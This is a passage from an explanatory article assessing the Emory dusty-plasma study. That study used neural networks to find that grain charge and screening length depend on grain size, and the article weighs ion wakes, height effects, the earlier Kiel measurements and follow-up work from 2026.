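Without shielding, the force at 1.2 millimetres would be 6.3 per cent of the force at 0.3 millimetres. It would be 5.5 per cent with a λ of 2 millimetres and 4.7 per cent with a λ of 1.2 millimetres. These values are hard to tell apart, especially because the fit gives most weight to the strong forces at short distances. A λ of 0.4 millimetres is much easier to recognize because it reduces the force to 1.5 per cent.

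If the small pair's λ was about 0.4 millimetres at the height of the comparison, the large pair's was a little under 1.2 millimetres, close to the longest value the method can measure. The evidence that λ was longer for the large grains is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was about three times as long.

### Could the difference in height explain it?

λ also changes with height. For the two small grains it was 0.42 millimetres at a height of 0.15 millimetres, but more than 1.2 millimetres above the edge of the sheath, which Yu places at a height of 0.26 millimetres. A small change in height can therefore alter λ as much as the difference between small and large grains did.

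Large grains float lower, where the small pair's λ was shorter. If the networks had failed to correct for height, the large grains should have appeared to have the shorter λ, but the team found that theirs was longer. The same error could have inflated the highest charge exponent, but it would have hidden this effect or made it look smaller.

However, too strong a correction for height could have made λ appear to increase with grain size, because the comparison used large grains near the top of their height range and small grains near the bottom of theirs. If the network overestimated how quickly λ increases with height within each grain's range, its values of λ would have been too long for the large grains and too short for the small ones.

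### How ion wakes could shorten λ

The fitted values of 0.42 and 0.48 millimetres are two to five times shorter than the 1 to 2 millimetres that Yu and colleagues expected from shielding by electrons alone.

The researchers attribute the difference to the wakes, which cancel more of the repulsion as the grains move apart. The total force therefore fades faster with distance than it would from the plasma's shielding alone, and a formula that leaves out the wakes can match it only with a shorter screening length, λ.

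The virtual-charge model shows how large this effect can be. In the earlier example, with half-charge wakes 0.3 millimetres below two grains at the same height, the wakes reduce the force to 82 per cent of its bare value at a separation of 0.3 millimetres, 64 per cent at 0.6 millimetres and 54 per cent at 1.2 millimetres. Although this example includes no shielding, fitting a screened Coulomb curve to these forces gives a finite λ of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 millimetres, depending on how much weight the weaker forces receive.

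The formula cannot match such a force exactly. In the model, the wake cancels at most half of the repulsion, however far apart the grains are, while exponential shielding keeps getting stronger with distance. This could explain at least some of the small, regular misfits in the Emory force curves.

Yu's interpretation in the thesis is bolder. Yu calls λ the Debye length and suggests that grain size can affect screening by ions and electrons "in new, unexpected ways". The preprint that introduced the wake explanation warns instead that the formula's parameters "must be carefully interpreted", although it still lists the size dependence among the team's discoveries. Howe and colleagues still used the older wording in 2026, when they described the Emory team as having obtained the "screening (Debye) length" of pairs of grains.

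### Do fast ions still shield a grain?

Some of the gap between the measured λ and the electron value may have nothing to do with wakes, because fast ions still provide some shielding. Carstensen (2013), in *Structure and Dynamics of Dust Clusters*, a thesis from the University of Kiel, gives a formula that covers both slow and fast ions:

λₛ² = λₑ² / [1 + kTₑ/(kTᵢ + mᵢuᵢ²)].

Here λₛ is the screening length, λₑ is the Debye length for electrons alone and uᵢ is the speed of the ions streaming past the grain. λₛ gets closer to λₑ as the ions get faster. For electrons at 1.4 electronvolts and argon ions at 2 kilometres a second, which are similar to the Emory conditions, λₛ is about 0.74 times λₑ. A λₑ of 1 to 2 millimetres therefore gives a λₛ of about 0.7 to 1.5 millimetres.

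That is still longer than the team's fitted values of 0.42 and 0.48 millimetres, so wakes or some other effect must account for the difference. The formula also assumes equal numbers of ions and electrons, which does not hold inside a sheath. But even if the ions do much of the shielding, the formula contains no property of the grains, so it gives the same λₛ for every grain at a given height.

Even without wakes, a larger charge could lengthen λ because it disturbs the ions more strongly. The Emory measurements do not separate this effect from that of wakes.

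### What the simulation tested

To check that their method had not created the size dependence, Yu and colleagues tried to recover the screening length, λ, from their simulated grains. The true value was 0.80 millimetres for every grain. The method gave 0.48 millimetres for a pair of small grains and 0.52 millimetres for a pair about 3.2 times as heavy.

The wakes shortened the fitted λ by 35 to 40 per cent, as the team's explanation requires. The method made λ only 8 per cent longer for the heavy pair than for the light one, far less than the difference in the experiment. The team concludes that the size dependence in the real data is not an artefact of the machine learning.

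However, the simulation did not test whether wakes can cause the size dependence. Every simulated wake had half as much charge as its grain, and the distance between grain and wake was the same for all grains. Wakes like these should give nearly the same λ for all grains, and they did. To reproduce the experiment, the team would have to give large and small grains different wakes.

The simulation also did not test whether the networks can separate the effects of height and grain size on the screening length λ, because λ was 0.80 millimetres at every height in the simulated plasma. In the experiment, λ changed severalfold over a fraction of a millimetre.

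The wakes of the large and small grains would also have to differ a great deal. If the large simulated grains had had no wakes, their λ should have come out near 0.80 millimetres, only about 1.7 times the small grains' 0.48. The ratio can be larger if the true screening length is longer. With a true length of 1.5 millimetres, the half-charge wakes of the virtual-charge model shorten the fitted λ to between about 0.5 and 0.7 millimetres, while grains without wakes keep the full 1.5, so the ratio is between two and three.

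Wakes could therefore produce a difference close to what the team measured, but only if large grains had much weaker wakes in proportion to their charge, or wakes at a very different distance. Yu and colleagues argue that λ should depend on the strength and extent of each grain's wake, but they do not show that these change enough with grain size to produce that difference.

In the laboratory's 2022 experiments, a simple wake changed λ by only about 10 per cent, but those experiments did not track the force over a wide range of distances. The simulation showed a much larger effect, which depends partly on how strong the team made the wakes.

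### A way to test the wake explanation

If large and small grains have different wakes relative to their charge, a large grain and a small one should exert unequal forces on each other even at the same height. The small grain's wake, which is stronger relative to its charge, would pull the large grain more than the large grain's wake pulls the small one.

In the example with a true screening length of 1.5 millimetres, suppose the small grain has a half-charge wake and the large one has none. The force on the small grain is then 1.2 times the force on the large grain at a distance of 0.3 millimetres, and 1.8 times at 1 millimetre. A difference in mass cannot explain this ratio, because the ratio changes with distance.

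After the correction for mass, the curves for the two grains with a mass ratio of 2.6 coincided over the whole range of distances. This suggests that the grains had similar wakes in proportion to their charge. But by the estimate above, their own values of λ differed by only about 30 per cent, so any mismatch would have been hard to see.

Comparing the smallest and largest grains in the run would be more informative. If their curves also coincide, differences in the wakes are unlikely to explain a threefold difference in λ. If the curves separate as the distance increases, with the weaker force acting on the large grain, that would be direct evidence for the wake explanation. Researchers could try this with the published code and grain paths, although the result would still depend on heights the grains rarely reached.

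### An earlier measurement in Kiel

Yu and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment had also found λ increasing with grain size. This was the rotating-electrode experiment whose charge measurements Douglass and colleagues later analysed. The researchers measured λ for pairs of equal grains by two methods, and only one method showed an increase. *Comparison of non-invasive diagnostics for particle charge and screening length*, a short 2010 paper by Carstensen, Greiner and Piel, lists both sets of results.

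| Grain diameter (micrometres) | λ from vibrations (mm) | λ from rotation (mm) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 0.49 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.86 ± 0.42 | 0.60 ± 0.16 |

For the first method, the researchers filmed the small random movements of a pair for 50 minutes. The two grains can slosh from side to side together, or they can breathe, moving towards and away from each other. The sloshing frequency depends only on the forces that confine the pair. The breathing frequency also depends on how steeply the repulsion changes with distance. For a screened Coulomb force between two grains a distance d apart, the two frequencies are related by

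(breathing frequency / sloshing frequency)² = 3 + x²/(1 + x), with x = d/λ.

Without shielding, x is zero and the right side is 3. The measured frequencies gave about 4.1 for the smaller grains and 3.8 for the larger ones. The researchers estimated that this method of finding λ magnifies errors in the frequencies about tenfold. They put the uncertainty in the larger grains' sloshing frequency at about 5 per cent, and moving the frequency from the bottom to the top of that range nearly doubles λ.

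For the second method, the researchers spun the upper electrode, which dragged the gas and the pair of grains around. Centrifugal force pulled the grains farther apart, and the researchers measured the distance between them at increasing rotation speeds until the pair separated. The shorter λ is, the more abruptly the distance grows just before separation. With this method, the larger grains had a slightly shorter λ than the smaller ones.

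The error bars overlap in both cases, and together the results are consistent with no effect of size. Carstensen and colleagues did not claim to have found an effect. They attributed the disagreement between the two methods to the uncertainty in λ, and instead emphasized the unexpectedly high charge on the larger grains.

The larger grains in the Kiel experiment also rested lower than the smaller ones. The journal version of the study, which Carstensen reprints in the thesis, includes estimates of the plasma density around grains of each size. If there were five times as many ions as electrons at both heights, these estimates give a screening length of 0.54 millimetres for the smaller grains and 0.64 millimetres for the larger ones. The thinner plasma around the larger grains could therefore lengthen λ by almost a fifth, even if grain size had no direct effect.

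The Emory study provides better evidence that λ depends on grain size, because it compares large and small grains at one height in the same cloud. The Kiel results do little to confirm this dependence, but they show that λ can be well below the electron Debye length without a correction for wakes. For the larger grains, Carstensen estimated a Debye length of 1.3 millimetres for the electrons and 0.74 millimetres for the fast ions. Combining the two gives 0.63 millimetres, close to the 0.60 millimetres measured with the rotation method.

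## What do the results change for dusty plasma theory?

The results matter most for calculations that apply a charge or screening length measured on one size of grain to grains of another size, and much less for experiments in which every grain is the same size. The Emory study does not show whether either effect occurs outside a plasma sheath.

### Calculations that use the two rules

Because the charge on a grain is difficult to measure, researchers may measure it for one size and calculate it for others. *Complex plasma research under microgravity conditions* (Thoma, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes the charge as scaling with a grain's surface voltage and its size. With the highest Emory exponent, a 12.8-micrometre grain would carry about 50 per cent more charge than the old rule predicts from a 9.46-micrometre one.

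An error of this size would carry over into anything calculated from the charge, such as the electric field in the plasma. *DustNET* (Wang, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which laser beams held a single glass sphere in a plasma and then released it. The researchers worked out the force on the sphere from its motion, then divided the force by the charge to get the field. For the charge, they used the value for another grain of the same size and material under the same conditions, so they did not need the size rule. If they had used the rule to scale up the charge of a smaller grain, and the true charge was 50 per cent higher than the rule predicts, their field would have been 50 per cent too strong.

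The effect is larger for the coupling parameter Γ, which compares the electrical energy between neighbouring grains with the energy of their random motion:

Γ = q²/(4πε₀akT).

Here a is the distance between neighbouring grains and T is the temperature of their random motion. Grains with a high Γ form a crystal, and grains with a low Γ move about like the particles of a liquid or gas. For grains with 10,000 electrons each, 0.5 millimetres apart and at 1,250 kelvin, Γ is about 2,700. Because Γ is proportional to the square of the charge, raising the charge by 50 per cent multiplies both Γ and the predicted melting temperature of a crystal by about 2.3.

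Shielding weakens the coupling, and physicists often allow for this by multiplying Γ by exp(−a/λ). At a spacing (a) of 0.5 millimetres, this leaves 29 per cent of Γ if λ is 0.4 millimetres and 66 per cent if λ is 1.2 millimetres. A threefold difference in λ therefore also changes the coupling by a factor of about 2.3. Multiplying this factor by the one from the charge exponent would be wrong, because the highest exponent and the threefold difference in λ come from different runs.

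Researchers can avoid both errors by measuring the charge and λ on the same grains whose coupling they want to know. The risk is greatest in mixtures, where a model needs the charge on grains of each size and the force between every combination of sizes.

Mixtures of grains of two sizes often separate by themselves. Huang, Schwabe and Du (2019), in *Identification of the Interface in a Binary Complex Plasma Using Machine Learning*, give two reasons. The forces from the plasma push large and small grains by different amounts, and the mixture can also be unstable, like oil and water. Their method locates the boundary between the sizes from image brightness, so it needs no rule for the grains' charges. But a theory that predicts whether and where a boundary will form has to include the charges.

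It also has to include the force between a large grain and a small one. If λ is the same for all grains, this force is the geometric mean of the force between two large grains and the force between two small ones at the same distance. This rule fails if λ depends on size. Suppose λ is 0.4 millimetres for small grains, 1.2 millimetres for large ones and the geometric mean, 0.69 millimetres, for a mixed pair. At a distance of 1 millimetre, the grains in the mixed pair repel each other about 20 per cent more strongly than the rule predicts. Extra repulsion between unlike grains would make the two sizes more likely to separate. The Emory team chose the geometric mean of λ for convenience, though, so the 20 per cent only indicates how large the effect could be.

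### Conditions the study did not cover

The Emory team tested only small clouds of plastic grains in an argon sheath at 0.75 to 1.2 pascals. The charge exponent more than doubled even within that narrow range, so the same exponents may not apply at 10 pascals or in another gas.

In the main body of a plasma, away from the electrodes, the ions move more slowly and the electric field is weaker. This region is hard to study on Earth because gravity pulls heavy grains down into the sheath. Thoma and colleagues explain that on the International Space Station, grains spread through almost the whole chamber, apart from an empty region in the middle. Three experiments have used these conditions since 2001, and researchers worldwide have published more than 130 papers on the results.

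We can learn little about those experiments from the Emory exponents. According to Thoma and colleagues, the earlier space chambers ran at pressures of 10 to 200 pascals, with plasma densities of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ particles per cubic metre. The density in the Emory chamber was 2 to 6 × 10¹³. Ion wakes can also form on both sides of a grain in the newest space experiment, PK-4. If wakes cause the size dependence of λ, that dependence could be quite different in PK-4.

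In 2023 researchers were studying whether to build COMPACT, a space chamber designed for pressures of 0.1 to 100 pascals and densities of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Those ranges include the Emory conditions, so researchers could use it to repeat the comparison of grain sizes without a sheath. If charge still rose faster than diameter, they could rule out the steep changes within a sheath as the cause. But large and small grains tend to separate even in space, so researchers would have to check that both sizes were in the same kind of plasma.

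Dust in nature often differs even more from the dust in the Emory experiment. Noctilucent clouds, which form high in Earth's atmosphere, contain grains about 0.3 micrometres wide, according to Wang and colleagues. These grains are roughly 30 to 40 times narrower than the Emory grains, and the electrons around them are at least 200 times sparser. The Emory experiment also did not include charging by sunlight, which affects dust on the Moon. The study gives no reason to change the charges that scientists calculate for either kind of dust.

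### Why identical grains hide both effects

An experiment in which all the grains have the same diameter d cannot test the charge rule. Whatever the exponent p, the charge is

q = Cd³ᵖ,

where C is a constant that depends on the plasma. Researchers who measure a single charge on a single size can match it with any value of p by changing C. OML theory can therefore predict the charge on such grains correctly even if it is wrong about how charge changes with size.

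Small differences between supposedly identical grains do little to help test how charge depends on size. The manufacturer of the 10.55-micrometre spheres that Shu and colleagues used in their melting experiments lists a spread in diameter of 0.14 micrometres, or 1.3 per cent. The charge would vary by 1.3 per cent under the standard rule and by 3.2 per cent if it scaled with mass to the power 0.80. Both are smaller than the Emory method's 5 to 10 per cent error on simulated grains. Shu and colleagues could not determine the individual masses exactly, so they used the average.

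For a similar reason, experiments with identical grains can't show that λ depends on grain size. At a given height, the grains all repel one another in the same way, so one λ, which includes any effect of the wakes, fits every pair. Separate experiments on two sizes could reveal a difference, but the two sizes would rest at different heights.

The charge rule could still matter in a large crystal that contains a few unusually large or small grains. Burton's laboratory had earlier seen melting in larger clouds begin with vibrations around such grains. How much one of these grains differs from its neighbours depends on its charge as well as its mass. In a sheath where grains bob 25 times a second, a grain 5 per cent heavier than its neighbours should rest about 13 micrometres below them and carry 1.6 per cent more charge under the standard rule. With an exponent of 0.80, it would rest only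 4 micrometres below them but carry 4 per cent more charge. A steeper charge rule would therefore bring the grain closer to its neighbours' height but make it repel them more strongly.

### What a better theory would have to explain

The Emory networks give force curves but no formula or cause, so other researchers cannot use them as a theory in place of the old rules. Their size labels apply only within one run, and their inputs do not include gas pressure, plasma density or electron temperature, so they cannot predict the force between two grains in another chamber, or in the same chamber at a different pressure.

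A theory of charging would have to start from those missing quantities and predict the charge on a grain of any size. If the high exponents are correct, it must explain why grains of two sizes at the same height have almost the same voltage at 0.75 pascals but very different voltages at 1.2 pascals. It must also explain why the effect stops before very large grains reach impossible voltages. The diameter cancels out in OML theory, so the new theory must include a process that depends on it. Yu and colleagues call for "more comprehensive theories of particle charging in plasma sheaths" but do not propose one.

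A theory of the force would have to predict the strength and position of each grain's wake from the grain's size and height. It should then reproduce the measured values of λ without fitting them separately for each pair. It would also have to predict the vertical force, which the networks did not measure.

Existing formulas for the wake do not do this. Howe and colleagues quote one that theorists derived for the potential at a distance r from a grain in a stream of ions:

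φ = (q/4πε₀r)[exp(−r/λᵢ) − 0.43(M²λᵢ²/r²)(3cos²ζ − 1)].

Here λᵢ is the Debye length of the ions, M is the speed of the stream divided by the ions' thermal speed, and ζ is the angle from the direction of the electric field. The first term is the screened Coulomb potential and the second is the effect of the wake. The formula predicted the structures that grains formed in the PK-3 Plus space experiment, but did less well for PK-4.

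The charge q multiplies both terms in this formula, so a larger grain has a stronger potential of the same shape. Fitting a screened Coulomb force would then give the same λ for every size. For grains side by side, the wake term also adds to the repulsion and fades slowly, which would lengthen the fitted λ, but the Emory team thinks wakes shorten it. The formula also cannot apply to ions as fast as those in the Emory sheath, because the wake term would be dozens of times larger than the screened Coulomb term at a distance of one ion Debye length.

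### How researchers used the results in 2026

Burton's laboratory has used the Emory study's map of the wake forces more than its findings on grain size. Shu and colleagues cite the study for how these forces change with distance. In their simulations, three grains averaging 10.55 micrometres across share a single screening length of 0.45 millimetres, and each has a virtual wake charge 0.135 millimetres beneath it. The simulated grains varied slightly in size, but the results were similar when the team made them identical, so the charge rule had little effect.

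Shu and colleagues' choice of 0.45 millimetres for the screening length is harder to reconcile with the earlier study. It is close to the values that Yu and colleagues obtained by fitting a formula without wakes, and they argued that wakes had made those values too short. Adding a wake to this screening length may therefore count part of the wake's effect twice. Shu and colleagues wanted their simulations to reproduce the general behaviour of the clusters, not precise forces, so any double counting probably does not undermine their explanation of the melting.

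Howe and colleagues, at Auburn and Baylor universities, are looking for a formula, which the Emory network does not provide. They say the network handles non-reciprocal forces "very nicely" but is slower and harder to interpret than an equation. They instead use sparse regression, which looks for the shortest equation that fits the data. A researcher lists terms that might appear in the equation, and the computer fits them all at once. It then drops every term with a coefficient below a chosen threshold, fits the rest again and repeats until no more terms drop out.

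A test reported in March 2026 used 200 simulated encounters between two grains that repelled each other with a screened Coulomb force. The grain positions included random errors of about 7 micrometres, or half a pixel in the PK-4 cameras. The list of possible terms included some deliberately wrong ones, such as forces that depend on speed. With the weak form, an averaging technique that the Emory team also used, the method found both correct terms, with coefficients of 0.967 and 0.962 compared with a true value of 1. Without the weak form, it found only one correct term, with a coefficient of 0.586, and kept a false term that depended on speed.

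This is still far from a formula for the Emory grains. The simulation had only two grains, with equal and opposite forces that did not depend on direction. The researchers also measured distance in units of the Debye length, so every candidate term for the repulsion already contained the correct screening length. The test therefore could not have found a λ that changes with grain size. To look for one, they would have to leave λ unknown or include terms with many values of λ.

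Howe and colleagues also produced 100 models and found no correlation between how accurately each predicted the grains' motion and how close its equation was to the true one. Researchers therefore can't choose the best equation by accuracy alone, and in a real experiment they wouldn't know the true equation to compare against. The team suggests combining accuracy with simplicity, and plans to try the method on more realistic simulations and on recordings of a few real grains.

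Wang, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also published a broader plan in March 2026, with co-authors including Burton, Nemenman and researchers from many other dusty plasma groups. They write that the field still has no unified "standard model" that covers everything from the charging of one grain to the motion of a large cloud. They want to build DustNET, a shared collection of data for training neural networks. It is patterned on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that helped to advance image recognition in the 2010s.

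DustNET could make the Emory results easier to test if it includes recordings of mixed grain sizes at many pressures. It will also contain simulated data. If the simulations use the old rule that charge is proportional to diameter, networks trained on that data will learn the rule too, and researchers might mistake the networks' output for independent evidence of it.

Burton and Nemenman hope to use their July 2026 Department of Energy award to move from a few grains to about 2,000. Their partners are Anatoly Spitkovsky, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, and Ammar Hakim of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Nemenman told Emory News that the ultimate goal is an equivalent of the ideal gas law for more complex systems. That law links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking each molecule. A similar law for grains of mixed sizes would have to account for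 how their charge and screening length depend on size, at least on average.

The existing method would be slow at that scale. Yu and colleagues note that training time grows with the square of the number of grains. Eighteen grains form 153 pairs, while 2,000 form almost 2 million. If training on 18 grains takes two to three hours on a desktop computer, training on 2,000 with a recording of the same length would take about three to four years. Using faster computers and ignoring pairs of grains that are far apart would help, but the team may need a different method.

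### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

No other laboratory appears to have repeated the measurements by early December 2026, 16 months after PNAS published the study. Howe and colleagues cite the study but don't test either of its findings on grain size. Shu and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the PNAS study, work in the same laboratory and did not mix grains of different sizes.

Training new networks on the published grain paths would check the team's analysis, but it wouldn't fix any problem with the recordings. An independent experiment would be more convincing, especially if it held grains of both sizes at the same height.

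The laser trap that Wang and colleagues describe might make it possible to compare the charges on grains of different sizes. It has held glass spheres 0.2, 2.0 and 6.2 micrometres wide in a radio-frequency plasma and can keep a sphere at different heights above the electrode. Researchers could release a small grain and then a large one from the same point and compare their sideways accelerations. The electric field would be the same for both, so multiplying the ratio of their accelerations by the ratio of their masses would give the ratio of their charges. With no other grains nearby, ion wakes and shielding between grains would not affect the result.

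For grains of 9.46 and 12.8 micrometres, the difference should be easy to see. If charge is proportional to diameter, the larger grain should accelerate 55 per cent as fast as the smaller one. If charge is proportional to mass to the power of 0.80, it should accelerate 83 per cent as fast. But the experiments that Wang and colleagues describe used pressures of 2.7 to 27 pascals, so researchers would first have to show that the trap works at about 1 pascal with these heavier grains.
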